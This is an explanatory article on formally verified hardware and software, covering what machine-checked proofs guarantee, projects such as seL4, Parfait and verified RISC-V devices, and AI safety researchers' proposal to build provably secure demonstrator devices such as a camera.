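# Formally verified hardware and software for security-critical uses: what can be built and what it guarantees

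## What a formal proof about a computer system guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a model of a computer system meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to chips, compilers, cryptographic code and operating systems. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core that keeps the programs on one machine apart), whose developers completed their first proof of correctness in 2009. In 2023 and 2024, several AI safety researchers proposed also using formal verification to build demonstrators, which are small working systems that show an approach is feasible. They wanted systems such as a camera or a communication network, with security proofs that start at the hardware, so that policymakers could see that such guarantees are possible. How much a demonstrator can show depends on what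 a proof about a computer establishes.

### The parts of a guarantee

Every such proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, a specification for a function that returns the larger of two numbers might require only that the result be at least as large as each input. A function that always returns the largest number the machine can hold would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require the result to equal one of the inputs. A proof will not reveal that this second requirement is missing, because proofs establish, as the seL4 project warns, "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

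The proof applies to a formal model of the system, not to the physical machine. The model is a mathematical description of the program, the hardware and their surroundings, and whoever writes it decides what to leave out. Proofs about software usually rely on a simplified description of the processor. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala (2024) point out that this description omits the configuration registers, which control how the chip works with its firmware. A security claim also needs a threat model, a stated list of what an attacker can see, touch and do.

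A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. Rocq (known as Coq until 2025), Isabelle and Lean, three widely used programs for writing proofs, each contain a kernel that does this. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can take experts years. But *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the Metamath system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The checker's result does not depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI found the proof, which explains much of the interest from AI safety researchers.

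The trusted computing base is everything, including tools and hardware, that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* largely lists such things, including about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. The developers have reviewed the unproved code by hand. They also have to trust that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider this much less likely to cause problems than the rest of the list.

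With these terms, the general form of a guarantee is short:

A ⟹ Beh(M) ⊆ Beh(S)

A stands for the assumptions, M for the system and S for the specification. Beh(M) is the set of all behaviours of M, where a behaviour is a complete record of the inputs and outputs of one run. The theorem is that if the assumptions hold, the specification allows every behaviour of the system. One assumption is always that the real machine acts as the formal model predicts. When an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but guarantees nothing about the machine. The seL4 developers give the example of a cosmic ray that changes the contents of memory.

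Engineers most often prove functional correctness in this form, which means that the program does what its specification requires on every permitted input. The seL4 project claims that its C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more". This matters for security because the proof excludes any behaviour that is not in the specification, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, even if nobody listed it as a danger.

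### Refinement, and how separate proofs join

A specification for a signing device might describe a single step, "sign this message", while the circuit goes through millions of clock cycles to carry it out. Nobody proves such a distance in one leap. The usual method is refinement, the relation in which a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. Refinement is the inclusion of sets in the formula above, and inclusion is transitive: if X ⊆ Y and Y ⊆ Z, then X ⊆ Z. Engineers can therefore build a chain:

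Beh(circuit running the machine code) ⊆ Beh(machine code under the instruction set) ⊆ Beh(source code) ⊆ Beh(specification)

A processor's instruction set defines the instructions it offers and the effect of each. A proof about the processor establishes the leftmost link. A verified compiler, or a tool that compares the compiler's output with its input, establishes the middle one, and a proof about the program establishes the last. By transitivity, Beh(circuit) ⊆ Beh(specification). Such a result is called end-to-end verification, which means one connected proof from the application's specification down to machine code or to the circuit.

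The intermediate descriptions do not appear in the final theorem, which removes a common source of error. Suppose the compiler's proof assumes that shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places gives zero. Several real processor families use only the lowest five bits of the shift distance, so they read 32 as 0 and return the number unchanged. The compiler's proof and the processor's proof can both be correct, yet the finished device will compute wrong results. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes this danger at every boundary where developers of adjacent layers hold subtly different assumptions. The team represented the application, device drivers, compiler and processor in Coq as one mathematical object. If two layers assume different behavior from the instruction set, their proofs cannot be joined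 and Coq rejects the combined proof.

A proof that a system behaves only in ways its specification allows does not by itself guarantee that the system keeps its secrets. For example, a specification might allow a device to answer a request with either 0 or 1. A device that always answers with the first bit of its secret key meets that specification but reveals the bit. If the specification does not cover response time, the delay can also depend on the key. A leak through timing, power use or another effect that the specification does not cover is called a side channel.

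Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, use a stricter relation for this reason. Their framework, Parfait, is for hardware security modules, single-purpose devices that perform operations such as signing with a secret key. They compare two worlds. In the real world an observer works with the circuit, setting its input wires and reading its output wires at every clock cycle. In the ideal world the observer faces an emulator, which can put questions to the specification and knows nothing else about the secret. If some emulator can imitate the circuit so well that no observer can tell the two worlds apart, the wires cannot be carrying anything beyond what the specification gives away. Athalye and colleagues call this information-preserving refinement, and proved in Coq that it is transitive too:

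M₁ ≈[d₁₂] M₂ and M₂ ≈[d₂₃] M₃ together give M₁ ≈[d₁₂ ∘ d₂₃] M₃

Here M₁ is the most detailed description and M₃ the most abstract. Each d is a driver, which translates commands at the more abstract level into signals at the more detailed one. The drivers compose along with the proofs. Parfait has five levels (specification, a programming language designed for proofs, C, assembly and circuit). For one signing device, the chain connects a 40-line specification with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. An outsider can read the 40 lines to learn what the device may reveal, but must still trust the driver at the top and the tools. The outsider must also trust an argument on paper that joins the proofs, because Athalye and colleagues wrote them in several systems. Erbsen and colleagues avoided that step by keeping everything in one system.

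### What testing leaves open

A function of two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 possible cases, about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Testers instead try a sample and hope that the function behaves similarly in the remaining cases.

A proof doesn't have to check inputs one by one because it reasons about them in groups. Suppose the function that finds the larger number returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. When a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least as large as both inputs and equals one of them. When a < b, the result is b, and the same is true of it. Every pair of numbers meets one of these two conditions, so these two steps cover all 2^128 cases.

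The difference between proof and testing matters most when someone is trying to make the system fail. A fault that appears for one input in 2^64 would almost never occur by accident, and random testing would miss it, but an attacker who has read the code can supply that input on the first try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) applies the point to AI models, noting that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

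Testing is still useful when a system has a complete proof. A test runs on the real machine, so it also exercises whatever the formal model left out. It can also expose a specification that differs from what its writers intended. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every change to its code, including some on parts it has already proved correct, to confirm that the kernel's interface is the one the developers intended.

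### Binary search: a sound proof and a wrong model

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. The program tracks the ends of this range as two positions, low and high. At each step, it checks the middle position and discards the half that cannot hold the entry. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and then tested it in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that Bentley's program contained a bug. Bloch's own version, in the standard Java library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

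The fault is in the line that computes the middle:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Bentley's reasoning depends on mid lying between low and high. This holds for integers of unlimited size: if low ≤ high, then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, and halving all three (with any fraction rounded down) gives low ≤ mid ≤ high. But an integer in Java normally has 32 bits and can hold values only up to 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low + high exceeds that limit, the result wraps round to a negative number.

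A search for an entry near the end of a list of 1.5 billion starts with low at 0 and high at 1,499,999,999, so mid is 749,999,999. The entry is in the upper half, so low moves up to 750,000,000. The next sum is 2,249,999,999, which is over the limit. The machine stores it as 2,249,999,999 − 2^32 = −2,044,967,297 and halves it to −1,022,483,648. The list has no such position, so Java stops with an error. In C the program reads some unrelated part of memory, with unpredictable results. The error occurs only in lists of more than 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion. (Bloch gives 2^30 as the threshold, but a list of exactly that length still fits.) Lists that long were not feasible when Bentley wrote, so his tests could not have found the error.

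Bentley's logic was sound, but his model of the integers was wrong because it put no limit on their size. He wrote his proof for human readers, but a proof checker given the same argument about ideal integers would accept it today. The same line is correct in Lisp and Python, where integers can grow without limit, as Open Source For You's *Joy of Programming* notes. Modeling the integers as 32-bit exposes the error immediately. Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* shows this in a worked example for a library that passes such questions to an automatic solver. The solver sets both low and high to 2,147,483,647 and obtains a midpoint of −1.

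A programmer can make the theorem true of the real program by writing low + (high − low) / 2, in which no intermediate value exceeds high. Alternatively, the programmer can leave the code alone and add an assumption that no list has more than 2^30 entries, which whoever uses the program must then ensure. The fix that Bloch first published for C was itself faulty because it added two signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in 2008.

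A proof checker can catch an error in the proof but not in the model. Only a person who compares the model with the machine, or a test on the machine itself, can find an error in the model. For a program that searches a list, the comparison concerns integer sizes, while for a camera that an attacker can open and probe, it includes the physics of the device.

### Why researchers proposed small demonstrators

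*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is about artificial general intelligence, AI at or above human level across most tasks. Its central argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The paper calls for powerful software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and for hardware that refuses to run anything without one. It cites Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, the paper argues, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a capable enough AI may find a way to do it. This is correct for the machine as the mathematics describes it, but the physical machine may not fit that description. Even if a proof exists, it may be impossible to find because it may be far too long to write down.

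In the same paper, Tegmark and Omohundro argue for starting small. Nobody knows how to write "do not harm humans" as a formal specification, but they consider it easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be easy to specify, but a thief with a stolen password would satisfy it. They name cybersecurity, private communication and critical infrastructure as areas where proofs would be valuable well before anyone can verify an advanced AI. Their challenge problems include trustworthy sensors, since an attacker might hack a single video camera and alter its stream, and a network with proven resistance to physical and software attacks. They also ask for useful applications, because these would motivate people to build the tools.

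Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, turned this into a wider research agenda called guaranteed safe AI. Its three components are a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They expect that "quick partial successes", such as secure logins, verified sensors and remote kill switches, are possible even if the most ambitious parts of the agenda fail. They want the proofs to extend to the hardware because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips. Their other reason is political, since parties who distrust each other can each check a proof for themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the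 inspections that made nuclear treaties possible.

The demonstrator is number 13 of the fourteen projects listed in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). The project, "Demo Networks", calls for small systems with proofs of security from hardware to software, such as a provably secure camera system and a provably secure communication network. These systems are meant to give "stakeholders and policymakers" evidence that guaranteed safe AI is feasible. Goldhaber and Omohundro observe that societies tend to act only after harm has occurred, and that politicians then want remedies quickly. They expect an AI-driven attack on a power grid or a financial system could serve as a "warning shot", and they want a working example ready when it comes.

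A single camera with a sound proof would show that such a camera can be built, but it would show less about guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from 0 to 10 and possible specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would bring. A camera with a machine-checked proof would reach level 9 for its verifier, but only level 3 for its specification, which would be written by hand and cover a few limited properties. The camera would not solve the agenda's open problems, which mostly involve specifications higher on the scale, for notions such as harm, and world models that have to include human beings.

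The proposal drew immediate criticism in the comments on the list. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper, disputed that any of the paper's approaches guarantee safety. He also bet Goldhaber that another project on the list, an unpickable mechanical lock, would not succeed. Omohundro partly conceded the point in the same discussion, writing, "Any formal security claim will always be relative to a specified class of attackers."

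### Four questions to ask of any verified system

The word "verified" on its own carries very little information. Anyone who meets it, on a data sheet or in testimony to a legislature, can ask:

- Which property does the proof establish? Functional correctness, for example, does not by itself keep a secret from leaking through timing.
- Which layers does it cover? A proof that stops at the source code leaves the compiler and the processor in the trusted computing base.
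- Which attacker does the threat model describe?
- Which assumptions remain, and who has checked them by other means?

The table gives the answers for seL4 and for Parfait's signing device.

| Question | seL4 | Parfait signing device |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Functional correctness; in some configurations also integrity (no change to data without permission), availability and confidentiality | Correct results, and no leak beyond what the 40-line specification allows |
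| Layers | Specification to C code, and to machine code on some processors | Specification to digital circuit |
| Attacker | A hostile program running on top of the kernel | Someone who controls the host computer and can set the device's input wires and read its output wires at every clock cycle |
| Assumptions | Correct hardware, assembly code and boot code; no misbehaving device with direct access to memory; for confidentiality, no leak through channels outside the model, such as timing | Correct specification, driver and proof tools; no physical attack, such as measuring power use or radiation |

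The seL4 developers verified a general-purpose kernel, but their confidentiality proof does not cover timing. Athalye and colleagues' proof covers timing down to the clock cycle, but for a device with one function and a simple processor. Neither proof covers an attacker who steals the machine and measures its power consumption.

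## Devices proved correct from application to circuit

Proofs that connect a program to the circuit that runs it date from the late 1980s. Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas, built a verified processor and two verified compilers for it, one for a language like Pascal and one for a language based on Lisp. LSI Logic fabricated a version of the processor, the FM9001. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) recounts the project and quotes J Moore, one of its architects, who called the languages "too simple to be of practical use". The languages had no input or output, so programs could not react to outside events, and the compilers could not run on the processor.

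The Verisoft project tried again in the 2000s with a more ambitious processor called VAMP. It is pipelined, meaning it starts on one instruction before it has finished the last, and it can execute instructions out of order, as fast commercial chips do. But the proof covered only a description of the circuit inside the proof software, and an unverified tool translated that description into Verilog. The team also proved about 1,500 lines of the compiler, the part that generates code, but not the parser or the input and output, and they had no proved route from the compiler's source to machine code for VAMP. Lööw and colleagues also recall the controversies over Viper, a British processor of the same era as the FM9001. They conclude that anyone who calls a processor verified has to be precise about what the proof covers and the lowest level of the design it reaches.

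### A light bulb that takes commands from a network

In 2021, Erbsen and colleagues described a verified light bulb that switches on and off in response to commands received through an Ethernet card. The device uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also implement. They wrote that all earlier efforts had made the task easier by limiting the application's interaction with the outside, inventing a simplified instruction set, or using unrealistic input and output.

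According to the team's abstract for a talk at the 2020 meeting of PLDI, a programming languages conference, the first version used a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC. The team then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in Coq, and showed that each replacement worked with the conventional version of the other. This tested whether their formal description of RISC-V matched commercial chips, which the proof could not establish. If the description had been wrong about an instruction the lamp uses, the verified compiler and processor could have shared the mistake and worked together, but the compiled program would have failed on the commercial chip.

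The finished chain starts with an application and device drivers in Bedrock2, a small language resembling C. A verified compiler turns them into RISC-V machine code. A pipelined processor, described in a Coq framework for hardware design called Kami, runs the code. In simplified form, the final theorem is:

(the program's bytes are in memory at the start) ∧ (the processor produces the trace t) ⟹ t is a prefix of some trace in Good

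A trace lists the processor's exchanges with its devices, in order. The processor reaches the devices by reading and writing certain memory addresses, so a typical entry records that it wrote a 1 to the address that controls the lamp. Good is the specification:

Good = Boot · ( Command(b) · Lamp(b) | Invalid | Nothing )*

The dot means "followed by", the bar means "or", and the star means "repeated zero or more times". After a start-up sequence, the device can receive a valid command b (on or off) and set the lamp to b. It can also receive a packet that is not a valid command and leave the lamp unchanged, or check the network card and find nothing.

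An auditor only has to understand the starting condition and Good. The theorem holds for any values the network card returns, so it covers every packet an attacker could send. An oversized packet, which could overflow a buffer in careless C code, has to count as Invalid, and the lamp stays as it is until a valid command arrives.

The theorem requires only that the trace be a prefix of a good one, and a trace that stops early still qualifies. The proof therefore rules out wrong actions, but a processor that froze after booting would satisfy the theorem. Good also places no condition on who sent the command, so anyone who can reach the device over the network can switch the lamp.

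The proof assumes that someone loads the right bytes into memory, and it does not cover the network card. Good describes the arrival of a packet as a pattern of reads and writes at the card's interface, so if the card reports a command that nobody sent, the lamp will still act on it. Below the processor, Lööw and colleagues point out that hardware proofs in this tradition, including those in Kami, relied on unverified tools to produce the circuit in a standard hardware language. The mathematics leaves less to doubt, because the team reported that the connected proofs use no axioms beyond the standard ones.

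### A garage-door opener with cryptography

In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) added a check on the sender. Their device is a small server that could operate a garage door. It changes one bit of state, open or closed, when it receives a network message that passes a test based on public-key cryptography.

Cryptography widens the gap between specification and code that the proof has to cover. The mathematical definition of an elliptic curve uses arithmetic modulo a prime number of around 256 bits. A 32-bit processor has to split each such number into at least eight pieces and carry between them, as in long addition. The specification in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* refers to the curve's mathematics, network packets and machine code, but doesn't include the code for splitting and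 carrying. The proof has to show that this code computes what the mathematics defines.

The server's theorem is also stronger because it rules out freezing. Erbsen's doctoral thesis on this line of work, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* (2023), describes a proof that the server's machine code will "always eventually" satisfy its specification. The proof also includes a fixed bound on memory use, so the program cannot run out of memory. It sets no deadline, however, so a server that took a week to open the garage door would still satisfy the specification.

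The theorem shows that the server acts only on messages that pass the cryptographic test, but not that a thief would need the key to produce one. That depends on the security of elliptic-curve cryptography, which assumes that a certain mathematical problem is difficult, and nobody has proved that it is. Athalye and colleagues observe that this proof, like the one for the light bulb, establishes a form of functional correctness and doesn't rule out information leaks.

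The garage-door opener's proof covers cryptography, which the light bulb's does not, but its specification is in terms of machine code. It therefore assumes a processor that follows the RISC-V rules, whereas the light bulb's theorem includes the processor. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless list the opener among proofs that cover software and hardware together. Because the RISC-V description is shared, the opener's proof could in principle be combined with a proof of a processor.

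Erbsen's thesis describes this work as a "several-year, several-person" exploration. The team used many methods and tools on the server, and Erbsen and colleagues report that their productivity varied widely across combinations of tool and task. A single estimate of the effort per line of proof would therefore mean little for a project like this.

### A compiler that runs on a verified processor

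CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, developed in the HOL proof assistant. The compiler's correctness theorem used to assume that the processor and the operating system behaved correctly. To replace some of those assumptions with proofs, Lööw and colleagues designed a simple processor called Silver and connected it to the compiler in a single theorem. They ran several existing programs on it, including a word counter, a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself.

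The word-counter proof covers a lower level of hardware description than the Kami projects because it gives a mathematical meaning to a subset of Verilog. A tool translates a circuit described in HOL into Verilog and, on each run, produces a proof that the two behave alike. The final theorem assumes that the input is no longer than about 5 megabytes, that the program and its input are in memory, and that the memory and other external parts behave as the model describes. Under these conditions, from some clock cycle onward, the processor has halted and its output is a prefix of the correct output. If the program reports success, the output is complete. The theorem allows the program to stop early when it runs out of memory, which the garage-door proof rules out.

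Joining the layers exposed a fault in the older work. Some of the compiler's assumptions about the alignment of memory addresses contradicted each other. No machine could meet them all, so the compiler's main theorem had guaranteed nothing about any actual program. The fault was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until someone tried to prove that a real machine met the assumptions. The first programs also failed to start on Silver because the team had the memory layout and start-up code slightly wrong. The compiler's start-up checks reported this as a lack of memory. The theorem permitted programs to fail for that reason, so the failures were consistent with the proof. The team has since changed the checks.

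Silver finishes each instruction before starting the next, and it takes about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. It sorts a 1,000-line file in a few seconds. Setting up the code between programs and hardware also took the team much more labour than they had expected.

The laboratory version still depended on much unverified hardware and software. Silver ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can configure, and the manufacturer's software converted the Verilog into a configuration for the chip. A separate ARM processor, running Linux and a Python script, loaded the memory and handled the text output. Lööw and colleagues consider the ARM processor incidental, since simpler equipment could load the memory and a few numeric displays could show the results.

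The theorem does not rule out leaking secrets through timing. It guarantees that, for any number of instructions k, Silver's circuit reaches the state that those instructions should produce after some number of clock cycles m. It places no limit on what m depends on, so it would still hold for a circuit that took longer when a certain bit of a key was 1.

### How refinement can lose a secret

Ordinary refinement checks one run at a time, but secrecy depends on a comparison between runs. Two lines are enough to show the difference:

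specification: reply := (answer, any byte)

program: reply := (answer, first byte of the key)

The specification does not specify the last byte's value, perhaps because it is padding that nobody reads. The program leaks eight bits of secret data with every reply and is still a correct refinement, like the device that answered with the first bit of its key.

Let Obs(K) be the set of replies that an observer might see when the key is K. If the answer is public, the device keeps its key secret when Obs(K) = Obs(K′) for every pair of keys K and K′. The specification meets this condition because the last byte can take any of its 256 values under either key. The program fails it because each key allows only one value, and two keys with different first bytes give different sets. Refinement can remove behaviours, and here it removed 255 of every 256, with the key determining which one stayed.

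Secrets can also leak through behavior that appears only in a more detailed description of the device, such as its timing. Suppose a device checks a four-digit PIN and replies yes or no. A natural program compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. Its replies are correct, but a description that includes timing shows that the device takes longer when more of the leading digits are correct. An attacker who measures the time can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 guesses, while someone who sees only the replies may need 10,000.

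*A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (2022) repairs refinement by also requiring, at each step, that the more detailed model not let an observer learn anything the abstract model keeps hidden. The case study applies this to a separation kernel, a small operating-system core that controls the flow of information between programs. The method covers refinement steps that add new variables, where side channels such as the PIN's timing can appear.

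Information-preserving refinement, the relation behind Parfait, uses the emulator to rule out both leaks. An emulator for the PIN device can query the specification about a guess, but it receives only yes or no. After a no, it has to reproduce the real circuit's delay, which depends on how many digits matched. No emulator can get that number from the specification, so the proof fails. If the programmer makes the device compare all four digits every time, the delay is constant and the emulator can reproduce it.

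The padding problem cannot arise in the same form in Parfait. A Parfait specification is a function that computes exactly one new state and one response from the current state and a command, so its writer cannot leave a byte unspecified. A fixed function then converts the response into bytes. When a command is malformed, the device must send a fixed reply and leave its state unchanged. A specification can still reveal secrets explicitly, for example by including a command that returns the key. Athalye and colleagues suggest separate methods for checking the specification for such mistakes.

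### Knox and Parfait

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich introduced this relation and a framework called Knox in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022). They verified three simple hardware security modules. One, a token that generates six-digit, time-based login codes, consisted of 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of C and assembly. Its specification was 10 lines long, excluding the definition of the code-generating algorithm.

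Knox compares the specification directly with the complete circuit, including the program in its memory. It runs the circuit symbolically, with variables in place of actual values, and passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides certain logical and arithmetical questions. This worked for the token but not for public-key signatures. A specification defines a signature in a few lines of mathematics, but the circuit computes it with heavily optimized code over millions of cycles, and the solver could not relate the two in one step.

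Parfait inserts levels between the specification and the circuit. A developer proves that the application code matches the specification, reusing HACL*, an existing verified cryptography library. Compilers translate the code to assembly. At the lowest step, a tool proves that the circuit carries out the assembly code without leaking anything more. The higher levels treat a whole command as a single step and do not model time. Timing is modeled only at the circuit level, so the last proof covers leaks from the source code, the compiler or the processor.

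Because Parfait runs the actual circuit, it does not need the common assumption that multiplication always takes the same time. HACL* is meant to take the same time whatever the secret, but it relies on that assumption. On the Cortex-M3, a widely used ARM processor, multiplication time depends on the numbers involved, so the code could leak secrets there.

It also handles the kind of mismatch between model and machine that invalidated Bentley's proof of binary search. In the models down to the level of assembly, a program has unlimited space for its temporary data, but a real chip has a fixed amount. The model used in the last proof includes that limit, so the proof would fail if the program could exceed it.

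The emulator for the circuit runs a second copy of the same circuit with dummy data in place of the secrets. When the copy is about to store the result of a command, the emulator reads the command from the copy's memory, passes it to the specification, and writes the specification's answer into the copy. The copy must then behave exactly like the real device, as seen from the outside. If the real program branches on a bit of the key, the device and the copy take different paths, their outputs differ in some clock cycle, and the check fails.

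Programmers have to write code that passes this check. The signing algorithm can fail for several internal reasons, such as a number being out of range, but the specification allows the device to reveal only that it failed. Stopping early would reveal the reason, so the verified program always computes a complete signature and, if anything failed, replaces it with zeros at the end.

The device produces 1.1 signatures a second at 100 megahertz, so each signature takes about 91 million clock cycles. A solver cannot compare two descriptions of such a long calculation at the end, so Parfait's tool compares the assembly program and the circuit at many points along the way. When it has proved that a register holds the same value in both, it replaces the two long formulas for that value with one new variable and continues. The tool checks 304 cycles a second, so one signature takes about 80 hours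 on a single processor core.

Human effort was much smaller once the tools existed. The framework is about 6,000 lines. Beyond that, the signing application needed about 500 lines of proof and the hardware about 310. A second application, which protects stored passwords, took two hours to write and prove. Moving everything to a different processor also took two hours and 10 new lines of proof, followed by 100 hours of computation. Athalye and colleagues do not report how long the first device took because they developed it together with the framework, so the two-hour figures cover only the work of extending a finished system.

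The verified device is eleven or twelve times slower than two commercial security modules, which produced 12.5 and 13.7 signatures a second. The same program produced 8.1 signatures a second when compiled with GCC, which nobody has proved correct. Athalye and colleagues attribute most of the loss to CompCert, the verified C compiler, but caution that the commercial devices use different processors. The slower speed may be acceptable for a device that signs a few certificates a day, but a busy server would need several devices.

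Parfait's proofs rely on Z3, an SMT solver that is larger than the proof checkers of Coq or Isabelle and whose answers no small kernel checks. One of Parfait's compilers has only a partial proof, on paper. The team also altered the main processor, Ibex from the open-source OpenTitan project, by removing one kind of reset and replacing the multiplier with a simpler description, so the proof applies to the altered version. Still, unlike Silver, Ibex was not designed for verification, which makes Parfait better evidence that the approach can work with existing hardware.

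### What the proofs cover, and where they stop

The five recent projects differ in how far their proofs reach, what they establish and what an attacker may do.

| Project | Layers | Property | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb (2021) | Application and drivers to a processor described in Kami | No wrong action, though the device may stop | Anyone who can send it network packets |
| Garage-door opener (2024) | Cryptographic mathematics and application to RISC-V machine code | Correct action, eventually, within fixed memory | Anyone who can send it network packets |
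| CakeML on Silver (2019) | Application to Verilog | Correct output, or an early stop if memory runs out | None modelled; any input up to about 5 megabytes |
| Knox (2022) | Specification to circuit in one step | Correct results and no leak beyond the specification | Someone who controls the input wires and reads the output wires at every cycle |
| Parfait (2024) | Specification to circuit through intermediate levels, including public-key signatures | As for Knox | As for Knox |

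Together they show that a connected proof is possible for a small device with one job, and that the proof can include timing if the processor is simple. No project in the table has all the properties listed there. The light bulb has a network connection but no protection against leaks, while Parfait's devices are protected against leaks but communicate over a simple serial link. A verified camera or network component that an attacker could reach remotely would need both a network connection and protection against leaks.

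All five devices also run one program at a time, without an operating system that shares the processor among several. seL4 supports several programs, but its proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. A processor with several cores would be harder still to verify, because each core can change memory while another is using it, and the proof has to account for every order in which the cores' reads and writes can happen.

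Ibex has a two-stage pipeline. Athalye and colleagues write that faster processors like those from Intel and AMD, which reorder instructions, would require new techniques. VAMP reordered instructions in the 2000s, but its proof covered only the correctness of results, not leaks. Long computations are also hard to check. Parfait's tool needs more than three days to check 91 million cycles on a processor much simpler than a laptop's, and a laptop running at 3 gigahertz gets through that many in about 0.03 seconds.

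Recent work has concentrated on the pieces that these devices lacked. Drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as network cards, account for most of the 1,057 vulnerabilities reported in Linux between 2018 and 2022. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a language for writing drivers that uses part of CakeML's verified compiler. Pancake's developers verified a fast driver for an Ethernet card and were, to their knowledge, the first to verify a realistic, fast driver for a non-trivial device. The light bulb also had a verified Ethernet driver, so their claim to be first depends on the new driver's speed. The proof about the driver's source code uses an automatic translation into a solver-based tool called Viper, which adds to what a user has to trust.

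A proved driver can still fail if its author misunderstood the device. Programmers usually learn how a device behaves from the manufacturer's datasheet, which is often wrong or incomplete. At the seL4 Summit (2026) in September, speakers described how they extract a verified specification from the device's Verilog and use it to prove Pancake drivers correct, working with an open-source RISC-V chip design called Serengeti. The process can also reveal faults in the device. It would close the gap at the network card in the light bulb's proof, although end-to-end correctness was still the speakers' goal. It also requires the Verilog, which manufacturers of commercial network cards and camera sensors rarely publish.

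*Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes RISC-V in Rocq in a form that proofs about compilers and processors can both use, with links to LLVM, a compiler framework widely used in industry. On the hardware side, the project has so far verified an arithmetic unit, the part of a processor that adds, compares and shifts numbers. Proofs about a complete, real-world processor and about general LLVM programs remain future work. The light bulb's team connected a compiler and a whole processor five years earlier, but they wrote both in Coq for the purpose, which made the task easier than proving things about tools and chips that industry already uses.

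None of these proofs covers manufacturing. VAMP and Silver ran on FPGAs, where the vendor's software arranges the circuit, and a custom chip would add a factory and its own design tools. Industrial equivalence checkers can compare the circuit before and after such a translation, but Lööw and colleagues note that these tools do not produce proofs that could be combined with their other proofs.

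## A secure camera as a test of what can be specified

The specification of the verified light bulb only has to cover commands and a lamp that is on or off. A camera is harder to specify because people want several things from it and its input is the visible world. *Provably Safe AI*, which proposes the camera, also lists tamper-evident sensors as a building block, but doesn't state the theorem to be proved for either.

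### Four properties that people might want

The owner of a home camera wants privacy: only authorised people should see the pictures. A theorem could compare the network traffic that an outsider observes when the camera films two different scenes, s and s′:

Traffic(s) ≈ Traffic(s′)

Here ≈ means that nobody without the decryption key can tell the two apart. Encrypting the pictures doesn't achieve this, because encryption doesn't hide how much data the camera sends. Video compression mostly stores what has changed since the last frame, so a person walking through a room produces more data than an empty room. The designer has to make the camera send data at a constant rate, or accept a weaker specification that lets outsiders learn when something moves.

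A court or a newspaper wants a signed picture to be what the sensor recorded. A digital signature is a value that a device computes from a file with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The property is:

(σ is a valid signature on picture p) ⟹ p = F(r) for some reading r from this camera's sensor

F is the processing that turns a reading into a picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only one colour, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *ProvCam*, which describes a camera module that signs its own videos. The camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, then reduces noise and sharpens edges. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to know what F does. If F includes an AI model that invents detail, a picture with invented detail meets the specification.

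Whoever runs the network wants isolation, so that an attacker who takes over the camera cannot use it against other machines:

every packet the camera sends ∈ Allowed

Allowed might contain only packets addressed to one recorder and sent below a certain rate. It should also restrict their format, because a malformed video could exploit a flaw in the recorder. This property is the easiest of the four to write down, since it doesn't depend on what the pictures show.

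Viewers want to know that the picture shows a real scene, but a proof about the camera cannot establish this. If a street and a screen showing that street send the same light to the lens, the sensor produces the same reading for both, so no calculation inside the camera can distinguish them.

### From the lens to the signing key

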